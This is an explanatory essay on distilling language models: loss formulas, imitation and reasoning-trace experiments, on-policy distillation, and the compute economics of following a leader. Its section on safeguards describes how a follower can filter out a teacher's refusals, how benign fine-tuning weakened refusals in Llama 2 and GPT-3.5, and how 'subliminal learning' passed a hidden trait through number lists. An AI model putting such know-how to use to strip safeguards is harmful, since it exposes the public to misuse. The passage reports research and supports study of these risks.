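Training adjusts the student to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far it is from the target. With pᵢ for the teacher's probabilities and qᵢ for the student's, both at temperature T, the distillation loss is

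loss = w × T² × (−Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ) + (1 − w) × (−log q of the correct word at T = 1)

The sum in the first term is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. In the example it is 0.90, compared with 0.77 for a perfect match. The factor T² keeps the first term from losing influence as the temperature rises. The second term gets smaller as the student gives the correct word a higher probability. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a much lower weight on the second term. If "sofa" is the correct word and w is 0.9, the loss is 0.9 × 4 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.17, or about 3.26.

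The first term changes each logit in proportion to p − q. It raises "roof" the most, because the student gives that word 11 points less than the teacher does, and it lowers "moon", which the student gives 17 points more. Training on the correct word alone would lower both, since both are wrong. The student therefore learns from the teacher's probabilities that a cat might sleep on a roof, even though the correct answer in this example is "sofa".

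On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test images and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large network's probabilities at a temperature of 20, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after they raised its general tendency to answer "3". They used the test results to choose the size of that correction, so the figure slightly overstates how well the method works. They also distilled ten speech-recognition models into one, which kept more than 80% of the accuracy gained by combining the ten.

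### Training on text answers

A customer of a closed model usually cannot compute this loss, because the service returns words and not the probability of every possible word. Two companies' models also tend to split text into different tokens, which makes their probabilities hard to compare. What a customer can do is write or collect prompts, send them to the teacher, discard the bad answers and run supervised fine-tuning on the rest. For a prompt x and an answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

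loss = −Σₜ log q(yₜ given x and the tokens before yₜ)

This is the same loss developers use in pre-training, applied to text the teacher wrote. A single answer shows only that the teacher wrote "sofa". A thousand answers to the same prompt would contain "roof" about 119 times and "moon" about 6 times, so a customer could recover the probabilities by buying enough answers. Developers generally prefer to spend the money on a wider range of prompts. As Epoch AI points out, calling this practice "distillation" uses the term more broadly than it was originally meant, but the broad sense is now the usual one.

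Developers can reuse an answer they buy from a stronger model in any number of training runs. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this was the attraction for Chinese developers short of computing power, according to Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

Stanford University's Alpaca made the method famous in March 2023. Its developers used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to write 52,000 instructions with answers, then fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on them, all for less than $600. In their own small blind comparison, judges preferred Alpaca's answers about as often as text-davinci-003's. Other groups soon made similar claims about imitating ChatGPT, and some people in the industry concluded that closed models would have no lasting advantage.

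In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this conclusion. They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online and answers from a research dataset. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal or better.

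On standard benchmarks, however, the imitation models were no better than their starting models at factual questions, programming or problem solving, and more imitation data did not help. The team also built a narrow dataset of 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers, modelled on a test called Natural Questions. ChatGPT scored 31 on that test.

| Score on Natural Questions | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
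|---|---|---|
| Before imitation | 17 | 20 |
| After imitating general conversations | 10 | 15 |
| After imitating answers to similar questions | 22 | 27 |

The crowd workers had mostly rewarded style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA did too 13% of the time. The most heavily trained imitation model did 81% of the time, almost as often as ChatGPT on a second try. The imitation model's answers sounded as confident as ChatGPT's but were more often false.

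Gudibande and colleagues argued that a model acquires its knowledge in pre-training and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it how to present what it knows. Fine-tuning on a thousandth as much text as in pre-training was therefore unlikely to close a large gap in knowledge. They thought broad imitation would need either a far larger dataset or a better starting model. They acknowledged that they had tried only simple methods, and the conversations they used predate reasoning models.

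### Reasoning traces

Florian Tramèr, who studies machine-learning security at ETH Zurich, compares a reasoning trace to a textbook with worked solutions. In NDTV Profit's *AI Distillation Dilemma*, he says that a student given only the final answers to complicated problems would find it much harder to learn to solve them. Fine-tuning trains a model to predict the tokens in its training examples. If the answer to a contest problem is "204", the student model practices predicting only a few tokens, and it can learn to predict them without learning any mathematics. A trace of several thousand tokens trains it on each step, including those where the teacher model corrects a mistake and tries another approach.

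*Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026) measured how much of the trace a student needs. Full traces produced the most accurate students across two teachers and several student sizes. Students trained on compressed traces kept up to 96% of that accuracy while writing much shorter answers. *When Internalization Fails* (2026) compared several shortened targets and found that the text a teacher writes after it has finished reasoning works better than a generic summary of the same length. Closed services commonly hide the trace but show this final text, so their customers still get useful training data.

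### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

DeepSeek ran the best-known experiment with traces when it released R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company generated 800,000 examples with R1 and fine-tuned other companies' open-weight models on them, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. R1 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. The table shows the students that DeepSeek made from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, and a Qwen2.5 model that it trained by reinforcement learning instead. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

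| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Reinforcement learning only, 32 billion | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
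| GPT-4o (no reasoning traces) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

These students clearly learned more than style, since contest answers can be checked by a program that ignores style. How much they learned varies by test. The smallest student keeps 86% of its teacher's score on MATH-500, the easier of the two mathematics tests, but only 36% on AIME and 26% on LiveCodeBench. It easily beats GPT-4o at contest mathematics but loses to it in programming and science. Random guessing would score 25% on GPQA Diamond, the science test. DeepSeek built its two smallest students from versions of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics, which probably tilts their results towards mathematics more than distillation alone would.

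Both 32-billion-parameter models started from Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek trained one of them with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science, but it scored 26 points lower on AIME than the distilled one. The DAPO team's improved recipe later brought the same starting model to 50 on AIME, which closes only a small part of the gap.

Reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes succeeds. DeepSeek found that its smaller models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer, and failed to improve. Distillation trains a student model on successful solutions that it might never have found by chance.

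The comparison leaves out the cost of first training the teacher, a large model, with reinforcement learning. It doesn't show that distillation can replace the later stages of training. DeepSeek expected reinforcement learning to improve the distilled students substantially, but left that work to others. It also thought that going beyond existing capabilities might still require stronger starting models and more reinforcement learning.

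Reasoning traces were not the only change that could explain why these results differ from those in *The False Promise*. DeepSeek's examples come to about 4 billion tokens by Epoch AI's estimate, some 27 times as much as the largest dataset in the 2023 experiments, and Qwen2.5 was a much better starting model than LLaMA. Gudibande and colleagues had named both conditions, so the results do not necessarily refute their paper. Teachers had also improved. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has worked on the Olmo models, argues in a lecture that training on model-written text succeeded only once teachers as good as GPT-4 were available. No experiment has separated the effects of the four changes, though the results with shortened traces suggest that the traces matter a good deal.

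### How much a few examples can teach

Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* states that a small DeepSeek model trained on 800,000 examples went from 14.6% to 45.8% on a popular mathematics test. It credits an unnamed study in the July 2026 *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics*. Neither number is among the scores that DeepSeek published for its distilled models.

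*Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a paper in that volume, covers the same subject but describes a different experiment. That experiment used fewer than 920 examples, and the abstract gives neither the 14.6% nor the 45.8% score. The rise from 14.6% to 45.8% is plausible, since DeepSeek's two smallest students scored 28.9% and 55.5% on AIME, but it has no confirmed source.

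More surprisingly, Hu and colleagues' student, trained on so few examples, outperformed both its starting model and models trained with reinforcement learning alone. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), apparently an earlier version of the study, describes the data as R1's answers to 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023. About one in seven of those answers was wrong, and the team left them in.

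Such a small dataset can't contain much new mathematics. Hu and colleagues counted words in the student's answers and found that after training it used logical connectors and human-sounding expressions much more often, tried several approaches to a problem and commented on its own progress. The starting model evidently knew enough mathematics to solve more problems than it usually did, and the examples showed it how to keep working. But the training and test problems came from the same kind of contest, so the experiment gives little idea of how well these habits would carry over to other subjects.

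*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) separates the effects of habits and knowledge by measuring both accuracy, the share of problems a model solves in one attempt, and capability, the share it solves at least once in many attempts. When the teacher's examples conveyed only a way of reasoning, the student became more accurate but could not solve a wider range of problems. When they also contained knowledge the student lacked, both measures rose. For a follower, a few hundred traces may therefore be enough to make a good pre-trained model more accurate, but teaching it new subjects requires data that covers them.

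Some claims of strong results from tiny datasets leave out earlier training. *Beyond Scaling Law* (2025) reports excellent results from 800 carefully chosen examples, but the models it compares were built on DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter student, which had already learned from 800,000. It also warns that adding more distilled data often makes a model worse on subjects that data doesn't cover. *Harnessing Negative Signals* (2026) makes a more credible case that better use of data can reduce the amount needed. Its 1.5-billion-parameter student learned from 131,000 traces, including incorrect ones that developers normally throw away, and roughly equalled DeepSeek's student of the same size on MATH-500.

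### Scoring the student's own attempts

A student trained on the teacher's text sees only situations that the teacher gets into. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it has no examples of how to continue, so it makes more mistakes. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* calls this compounding error. Even a student with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in a hundred steps.

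On-policy distillation addresses the problem by letting the student write the answers. The teacher then scores every token, as *Latent-MOPD* (2026) describes. "On-policy" is a term from reinforcement learning for data that the model in training has produced itself. The loss that *Nash-MOPD* (2026) sets out compares the two models' probabilities for the next token at each point of the student's answer:

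divergence = Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ ÷ pᵢ)

It then averages this over all the tokens. In the example of the sleeping cat, the divergence at a temperature of 1 is 0.26. The word "moon" adds 0.34, because the student gives it a probability of 11.4% and the teacher only 0.6%, while the other two words together subtract about 0.08. The loss therefore comes mainly from words that the student is likely to write and the teacher is not.

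Reinforcement learning typically gives an attempt a single reward at the end. On-policy distillation identifies which tokens were bad, so the student can learn more from each attempt. The student still has to generate the attempts, which takes a lot of compute when answers are long. *Fast and Effective On-Policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) reports that scoring only the beginning of each answer works as well and cuts training compute by a factor of 2 to 40.

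On-policy distillation is hard to do through a paid interface. The documentation of verl's *Recipe*, a training library, specifies that the teacher has to return probabilities for many candidate tokens at every position of each attempt. Closed services rarely give such probabilities for text that the customer supplies. The scores also go out of date, because the student changes with every update and soon makes different mistakes. A developer can reuse a stored answer for years but would have to keep paying for new scores throughout the run. A customer could instead ask the teacher for a grade or a written correction, but the student would then no longer get a target for each token, which brings back some of the problem that on-policy distillation was meant to solve.

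For these reasons the method suits developers that run the teacher themselves. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes how Xiaomi used reinforcement learning to train specialist models in different subjects, then had one student learn from all of them. The student equalled or beat the best specialist in most subjects. An open-weight model from another developer can also serve as a teacher, since anyone who downloads it can read its probabilities. *Latent-MOPD* goes further and trains the student to match the teacher's internal states, which no paid service offers.

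### Choosing a teacher

Several experiments have found that a weaker model can be a better teacher than a stronger one. The OpenThoughts project, which builds public training data for reasoning models, ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on the steps of its recipe. It chose Alibaba's QwQ-32B as its teacher, although DeepSeek-R1 scores higher on the project's target benchmarks. Its 7-billion-parameter student, trained on 1.2 million examples from QwQ-32B, scored 53% on the 2025 AIME, about 15 points above DeepSeek's own student of that size. The teacher accounts for only part of this lead, because the project also chose its questions more carefully and used more of them.

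*Not All Correct Answers Are Equal* better isolates the teacher's effect. Its researchers gave the same 1.89 million prompts to DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B and a much smaller model called AM-Thinking-v1, kept the verified answers and trained a student on each set. The student trained on AM-Thinking-v1's answers did best on all four benchmarks, scoring 84.3 on the 2024 AIME. The same team had built AM-Thinking-v1, so it had an interest in this result. It attributes the result to that model's answers, which varied more in length and were easier for a language model to predict.

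A student may also be too weak to learn well from its teacher. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) reports that small students learn better from short, simple reasoning than from long traces, and best from a mixture of both. Griot and colleagues, however, found that full traces work best even for a student with 0.8 billion parameters. The two comparisons differ in what replaced the long traces. A compressed trace leaves out steps but may be just as hard to follow, while a smaller teacher can supply simpler reasoning.

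A student model's size also limits the breadth of its abilities. According to Epoch AI's essay, OpenAI's "mini" models do worse on questions that need a lot of factual knowledge, and the essay's author would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of abilities. A follower with enough compute can avoid most of this problem by pre-training a large model of its own, but it has to pay for that pre-training.

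### Where distillation enters a current recipe

In August 2026 the technology analyst Ben Thompson wrote that distillation was now happening during reinforcement learning and was becoming more important. Lambert disagreed in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. He doubts that Chinese laboratories use the strongest American models this way, because they are too expensive to call throughout a run and are unreliable graders. Anthropic has said that DeepSeek and others sent its models requests that looked like part of a reinforcement-learning pipeline. Lambert replies that the volume was very small, and that the samples were probably used to initialise an internal model or run a small training experiment.

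In his account, distillation matters mainly in supervised fine-tuning or just before it, in a stage called midtraining. A developer assembles around a million prompts, obtains good answers with their reasoning, and trains the model to predict them. The prompts are often the hardest part. His textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also stresses choosing prompts and filtering answers. Some Chinese models introduce themselves as Claude because they were trained to predict another model's text and learned that phrase along with the rest.

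Lambert says this first round of fine-tuning helps most when a developer enters a subject where it is far behind, and gives the physics benchmark CritPt as an example. Afterwards, the developer still has to generate more answers with its own model, keep the good ones, train again and then run extensive reinforcement learning. Lambert also thinks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came out too late for its outputs to have been used to train GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, two leading Chinese models of 2026.

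Lambert concludes that distillation contributes a shrinking share of a model's final performance because reinforcement learning now adds much more. He points out that the OpenThoughts and Olmo teams struggled to improve their recipes by switching to the strongest teachers, so the most advanced closed models may not be the teachers followers most need. His post contains no measurements, and he has not seen the Chinese companies' training recipes. He is also a prominent supporter of open models, whose developers have an interest in this conclusion. But he has built such recipes himself, unlike most people arguing about distillation.

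Hindustan Times draws the opposite conclusion from the growth of reinforcement learning. It reports that American companies now spend more than half of their computing resources on related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A follower can train on the resulting answers and obtain skills that were expensive to discover. Both views can be right, because distillation can supply a smaller share of the final performance and still save more money if the skills it supplies have become more expensive to learn from scratch. DeepSeek's comparison of its two 32-billion-parameter models supports the idea of such a saving, but nobody has published a similar comparison for today's frontier models.

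### Do a teacher's safeguards transfer?

Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons. A student model can learn this behaviour like any other if the examples include it. Gudibande and colleagues found that models became less toxic as they imitated more ChatGPT conversations, because they learned to decline requests as ChatGPT did. Their dataset covered many kinds of requests, including some that ChatGPT had refused.

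A follower that collects a stronger model's answers to mathematics and programming questions would get few refusals, and it can filter those out. Fine-tuning on the answers may even weaken the student's existing safeguards. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on harmless instructions made Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo more likely to answer harmful requests.

Some safeguards run outside the teacher model, so training a student on the teacher's answers doesn't transfer them. DeepSeek's own service, for example, checks users' questions against a list of sensitive terms and has a second model review the flagged conversations. On the company's internal test of 1,120 questions, R1 gave unsafe answers 25.2% of the time without this system and 8.5% with it, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. Anyone who offers a student of R1 to the public has to build an equivalent system, though people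 who download the student can run it without one.

Traits sometimes pass from teacher to student without appearing in the text. In a 2025 experiment, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues had a model with a preference for owls write lists of numbers. A second model fine-tuned on those lists showed a stronger preference for owls too. This effect, which they called subliminal learning, occurred when both models were built from the same starting model and generally did not occur otherwise, so it is unlikely to carry a leader's safeguards into a follower's separately pre-trained model.

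Anthropic argues that Chinese developers have been releasing near-frontier models without protection against misuse, Hindustan Times reports. The company has a commercial reason to object to distillation, but its concern is credible because a follower chooses which of the stronger model's answers to train on, and its own model can learn to program without copying the refusals.

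## How much cheaper is catching up than getting there first?

Economists have measured how much imitators save in other industries. Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981), in *Imitation Costs and Patents*, collected figures from large American companies on 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. They compared each product's cost to the innovator with the cost of imitating it legally. Rivals had already imitated 34 of the products. For the other 14, the innovating company estimated the cost of imitation.

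Mansfield's later survey, *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, found that imitators spent about 65% as much as innovators on average and took about 70% as long. The survey timed each company from the start of its own research to its product's launch, so the 70% figure does not show how far behind the imitator was. The cost ratio varied widely between products, and for about half of them it was either below 40% or above 90%. For about one in seven, imitation was no cheaper than innovation, often because the innovator had specialised know-how that its patents did not reveal. Patents raised the cost of imitation by a median of only 11%, though by about 30% for prescription drugs.

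AI followers may save more than the imitators Mansfield studied. His ratios cover all of a company's costs, including the factory, equipment and marketing, and an imitator had to build much the same factory as the innovator. The nearest counterpart to that factory in AI is the compute for the final training run, and the amount needed for a given capability falls every year. Followers can also train their own models on a rival model's answers, whereas taking apart a rival's machine only showed an imitator how it worked.

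A study like Mansfield's would need a leader's and a follower's cost records for the same capability, which AI companies do not publish. Researchers have instead measured how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls.

### How fast the required compute falls

The older standard figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Using more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023, they found that the pre-training compute needed to predict the text in two standard collections equally well halved about every eight months. That is a reduction by a factor of about 2.8 a year (2^(12/8)), which most writers round to 3. The 95% interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to yearly reductions by factors of 5.3 to 1.8.

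This estimate leaves out post-training and ends before reasoning models. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that without that assumption, the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower, according to an Epoch AI essay by Anson Ho, the study's lead author.

A more direct way to measure catch-up progress is to choose a capability and track the least training compute used by any model that has reached it. Aaron Scher did this for models from 2023 to 2025 in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, advocates halting the development of superhuman AI. Scher took compute estimates from Epoch AI and measured capability with a ten-benchmark average from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. For each threshold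 score, he plotted the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, then fitted a line whose slope gives the yearly fall in compute needed.

The estimates varied widely by threshold, from about 2× to about 30,000× a year. Scher averaged them on a logarithmic scale, with weights he chose, and got 57×, which he rounded to 60×. The median was 16×. Taking other research into account, he expected about 20× for the coming year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

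Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-72B with about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Seven and a half months later, its Qwen3-30B-A3B did better with about 7.8 × 10²³, an elevenfold reduction that corresponds to about 46× a year. Alibaba made both models, so none of this reduction required copying a competitor. It also trained the newer model on outputs from larger Qwen3 models, and the elevenfold figure excludes the compute for those larger models. The newer model generated about seven times as many tokens to complete the index's tests, so some of the compute moved from training to use.

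Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, raised several objections in the comments on Scher's post. He first argued that the high figures came from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, which have a reputation for wasting compute, so almost any later model looks efficient beside them. When Scher reran the analysis without either model, the weighted figure fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×, and Shah withdrew the claim.

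Shah's other objections are harder to answer. Developers increasingly tune their models to well-known benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data, so newer models' scores exaggerate their abilities. The comparison also ignores the extra compute that reasoning models use to answer, which makes them look more efficient than they are. Shah also doubted the method because its results varied so widely, but he agreed that 3× was too low. Both men forecast how far the minimum compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's September 2025 score would fall by September 2026. Scher expected a twentyfold fall and Shah about thirteenfold, though Shah thought the index would overstate real catch-up progress.

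Shah had also co-written *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), an Epoch AI study whose main estimate comes from an equation:

C = k × log F + b

C is a capability score that combines results from dozens of benchmarks, F is the training compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. The constant k measures how much capability a model gains from more compute alone. To estimate it, the researchers compared models of different sizes within three of Meta's Llama families, since Meta trained each family with a single recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed C therefore falls each year by a factor of

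exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The result is very sensitive to k, which was estimated from only twelve models. The Llama 2 family alone gives 4× a year and Llama 3.1 gives 20×, and the confidence intervals together run from 1× to 50×. When the researchers estimated k from all models with known compute, the figure fell to 2.7×. They also fitted lines as Scher did and got a median of 10×, with results from 2× to 400×. They trusted these lines less, with some reason, because models released close together can imply implausible rates. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute, which would imply a yearly rate of 5¹², or about 244 million.

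The 6× figure is closer to a measure of frontier progress, because it is based on the most capable models and excludes those known to be distilled. Frontier progress is hard to observe, since measuring it requires estimating how well an older method would have performed with far more compute than anyone gave it at the time. The fitted lines measure catch-up progress, which matters more for a follower's costs. However, they run through the cheapest models that reach each level, so a typical follower saves less.

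*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, and estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about 3.5× a year. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found that the price users pay to run a model that achieves a given benchmark score fell 5× to 10× a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Part of this fall came from cheaper chips and from competition, which reduces sellers' margins. To remove both effects, they looked only at open-weight models, which any hosting company can offer, and divided by the fall in hardware prices. After these adjustments, the price fell about 3× a year.

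| Source | Held fixed | What falls | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Accuracy at predicting text | Pre-training compute | about 3× |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Length of tasks completed | Training compute | about 3.5× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, equation | Combined benchmark score | Training compute, distilled models excluded | 6× (1× to 50×) |
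| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted lines | Narrow band of the same score | Smallest training compute | 10× (2× to 400×) |
| Epoch AI, best guess | Capability in general | Training compute, including post-training | 10× (2× to 50×) |
| MIRI | Minimum score on an index | Smallest training compute | 16× median, 60× weighted |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Score on one benchmark | Price of running the test | 5× to 10× |

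The seven estimates in the table are not fully independent, because Ho worked on four of them and MIRI used Epoch AI's compute data. Most still show that a follower needs several times less compute a year later, and most of the newer estimates meant to include post-training are higher than the older 3× estimate.

### What the yearly figures mix together

A tenfold yearly fall would compound to a millionfold fall over the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI finds this hard to reconcile with how similar the two models' designs are, and thinks better data explains much of the progress. Developers now filter their training text heavily, pay experts to write examples and generate synthetic data with other models.

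In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes separates the different kinds of improvement. He attributes a large share of the progress to the transformer and to "Chinchilla", a 2022 correction which showed that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Apart from these two, he thinks better learning algorithms have raised training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. Other improvements let models handle longer texts or make better use of particular chips, though gains from chip use are limited because a chip cannot be busy more than 100% of the time. Byrnes treats better data, including distillation, as a separate category.

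Byrnes's main example is nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73 of computing, compared with about $43,000 for the original in 2019. The cost therefore fell 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5× a year. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, better use of the chips for 2.5 and better data for 8. Excluding his estimate for hardware, the cost fell about 1.9× a year. He chose these factors as guesses that multiply to 600, and he acknowledges that he has never trained a language model. Still, the example shows how much a very late follower can save by using published methods and public data.

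Some gains also depend on how much compute a developer has. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older design to the transformer, and most of the rest to the Chinchilla correction. Both save more compute in larger runs. Measured progress can therefore continue for years after a discovery because developers are training larger models, and a follower with few chips benefits less. However, the experiments all used less than 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated to runs a hundred thousand times larger.

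These sources of progress cost a follower different amounts, but a single yearly rate combines them. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction have been public for years and are free to use. Expert-written data costs a follower as much as it costs anyone else, unless the follower can get similar material from a leader's model.

### What a delay saves

If the required compute falls by a factor of g each year, a follower that trains t months after the leader needs this share of the leader's compute:

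share = g^(−t ÷ 12)

| Fall per year | After 4 months | After 8 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 69% | 48% | 33% |
| 6× | 55% | 30% | 17% |
| 10× | 46% | 22% | 10% |
| 20× | 37% | 14% | 5% |
| 60× | 26% | 6.5% | 1.7% |

The disagreement between the estimates matters less for a short delay. At the highest rate, a follower four months behind needs a little over a third of the compute it would need at the lowest rate, while a follower a year behind needs one-twentieth. Even at 3× a year, a follower four months behind saves almost a third of the compute for its final training run.

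These savings include everything a follower gains by waiting, so the table does not show how much comes from copying. It also covers only the final training run, which accounts for a minority of R&D compute spending.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates the rate of progress with and without distilled models. The main estimate was about 5× a year with them and 6× without, so distillation did not visibly speed up progress. But this comparison does not cleanly isolate the effect of copying. Developers rarely disclose whether they trained on another model's outputs, and the models classed as undistilled probably include some that were. Including the distilled models also added another family, Qwen2.5, which changed the estimate of k.

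### How much compute distillation saves

Experiments on distillation give a better idea of how much compute a follower saves. Epoch AI estimates that a follower can get close to a leader's broad capabilities with several times less compute by training on the leader's outputs. Epoch calls this a weak guess, and the evidence is a few cases that measure different things.

DeepSeek trained a set of student models on R1's answers. For a given score on GPQA Diamond, a science test, a student needed several times less pre-training compute than an ordinary Qwen2.5 model. On the MATH benchmark, it needed at least a hundred times less. This difference suggests that the saving on one subject is a poor guide to the saving on others. According to a note in Epoch AI's essay, the students learned from R1's full probabilities. However, DeepSeek's own report describes ordinary fine-tuning on R1's text, which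 an outside customer could also do, so the result is more relevant to followers than the note implies.

The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 outperformed the best comparable open models on several benchmarks after training on about a sixth as many tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so for models of equal size, pre-training took about a sixth of the compute. Because Olmo 3's recipe combined distillation with many other improvements, Epoch AI treats this sixfold saving as an upper limit on what distillation contributed.

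OpenAI's "mini" models provide a broader test. People who compared answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini, its distilled version, only about 56% of the time, although the mini version probably has several times fewer parameters. If OpenAI trained both on similar amounts of text, the smaller model needed several times less compute. But the parameter counts are inferred, and the mini models do noticeably worse on some benchmarks. OpenAI could also use its own models' probabilities and internal workings, which a competitor could not.

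Some reported savings are much larger. DistilBERT, a 2019 compression of Google's language model BERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance with only 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT itself. This makes the figure misleading for a company that compresses its own model, because it had to train the original too. A follower that learns from a competitor's model doesn't have to train the original. But DistilBERT's developers started from BERT's parameters, so a customer of a closed model could not have used the same method.

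The cost of distillation also excludes the student's starting model. DeepSeek's examples came to about 4 billion tokens, while Alibaba had pre-trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion, so one pass through the examples adds about 0.02% to a student's training compute. The students were cheap to make mainly because Alibaba had already paid for the pre-training and released the model for free.

### DeepSeek-R1 and o1

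Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and o1 about ten times as much, 4 × 10²⁵. The R1 figure is fairly reliable because DeepSeek disclosed that V3, the model it turned into R1, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the standard six operations per parameter per token, that is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP before any reinforcement learning. Epoch AI calls its o1 figure a "speculative guesstimate". It assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute on post-training.

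Some of the tenfold difference comes from waiting. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, most of the compute for both models went into pre-training, so the relevant delay is the one between the underlying models. DeepSeek released V3 about seven and a half months after OpenAI released GPT-4o. If the required compute falls tenfold a year, it drops to 24% of its original level over that period, leaving a factor of about 2.4 unexplained. If it falls twofold a year, the low end of Epoch AI's range, a factor of 6.5 is unexplained. If it falls fiftyfold, the high end, the delay accounts for the whole difference.

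Any remaining difference could have several causes. DeepSeek may have trained on OpenAI's outputs, as OpenAI alleges. Its model also had an unusually efficient design, and R1 did not match o1 on every test. The guess for o1 could easily be wrong by a factor of 2.4. The comparison is therefore about as consistent with no saving from copying as with a large one.

### What DeepSeek's published costs left out

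DeepSeek's costs became famous in January 2025, when investors and journalists compared them with the billions American companies were spending. Its technical report on V3 listed 2.788 million chip-hours for training, which cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The supplement to its 2025 journal paper on R1 put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000. Some news reports then gave that figure as the cost of R1, leaving out the cost of V3, on which R1 was built. The two together come to about $5.9 million.

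The V3 report stated that its figure covered only the official training run and left out earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out salaries. It prices the chips as if DeepSeek had rented them by the hour, so it doesn't show what DeepSeek had to invest in its own computing cluster. Epoch AI, which estimated R1's compute, considers many of the claims about R1's low cost overstated.

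Denain and Wu's figures for other companies allow a rough estimate of the spending missing from DeepSeek's figure. MiniMax spent about $3.40 on other R&D compute for every dollar it spent on final training runs, and OpenAI spent about $9.40. If DeepSeek's ratio was between the two, it spent another $20 million to $55 million on experiments, data generation and unreleased models, on top of $5.9 million for final runs. This range is an illustration, since DeepSeek has not published the real amount.

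The $5.9 million figure covers only DeepSeek's final runs, while OpenAI's annual budget covers its entire research programme, so comparing the two is unfair. The estimates above suggest that DeepSeek's final runs used perhaps a tenth of the compute of OpenAI's, with much of the difference due to the later date. Nobody outside the two companies has figures for the total cost of reaching the capability.

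### The price of a leader's answers

The cost of buying training data from a leader's model is easier to work out. At an assumed price of $20 per million output tokens, a follower could buy 4 billion tokens, as many as DeepSeek used to train R1's students, for

4,000 million ÷ 1 million × $20 = $80,000

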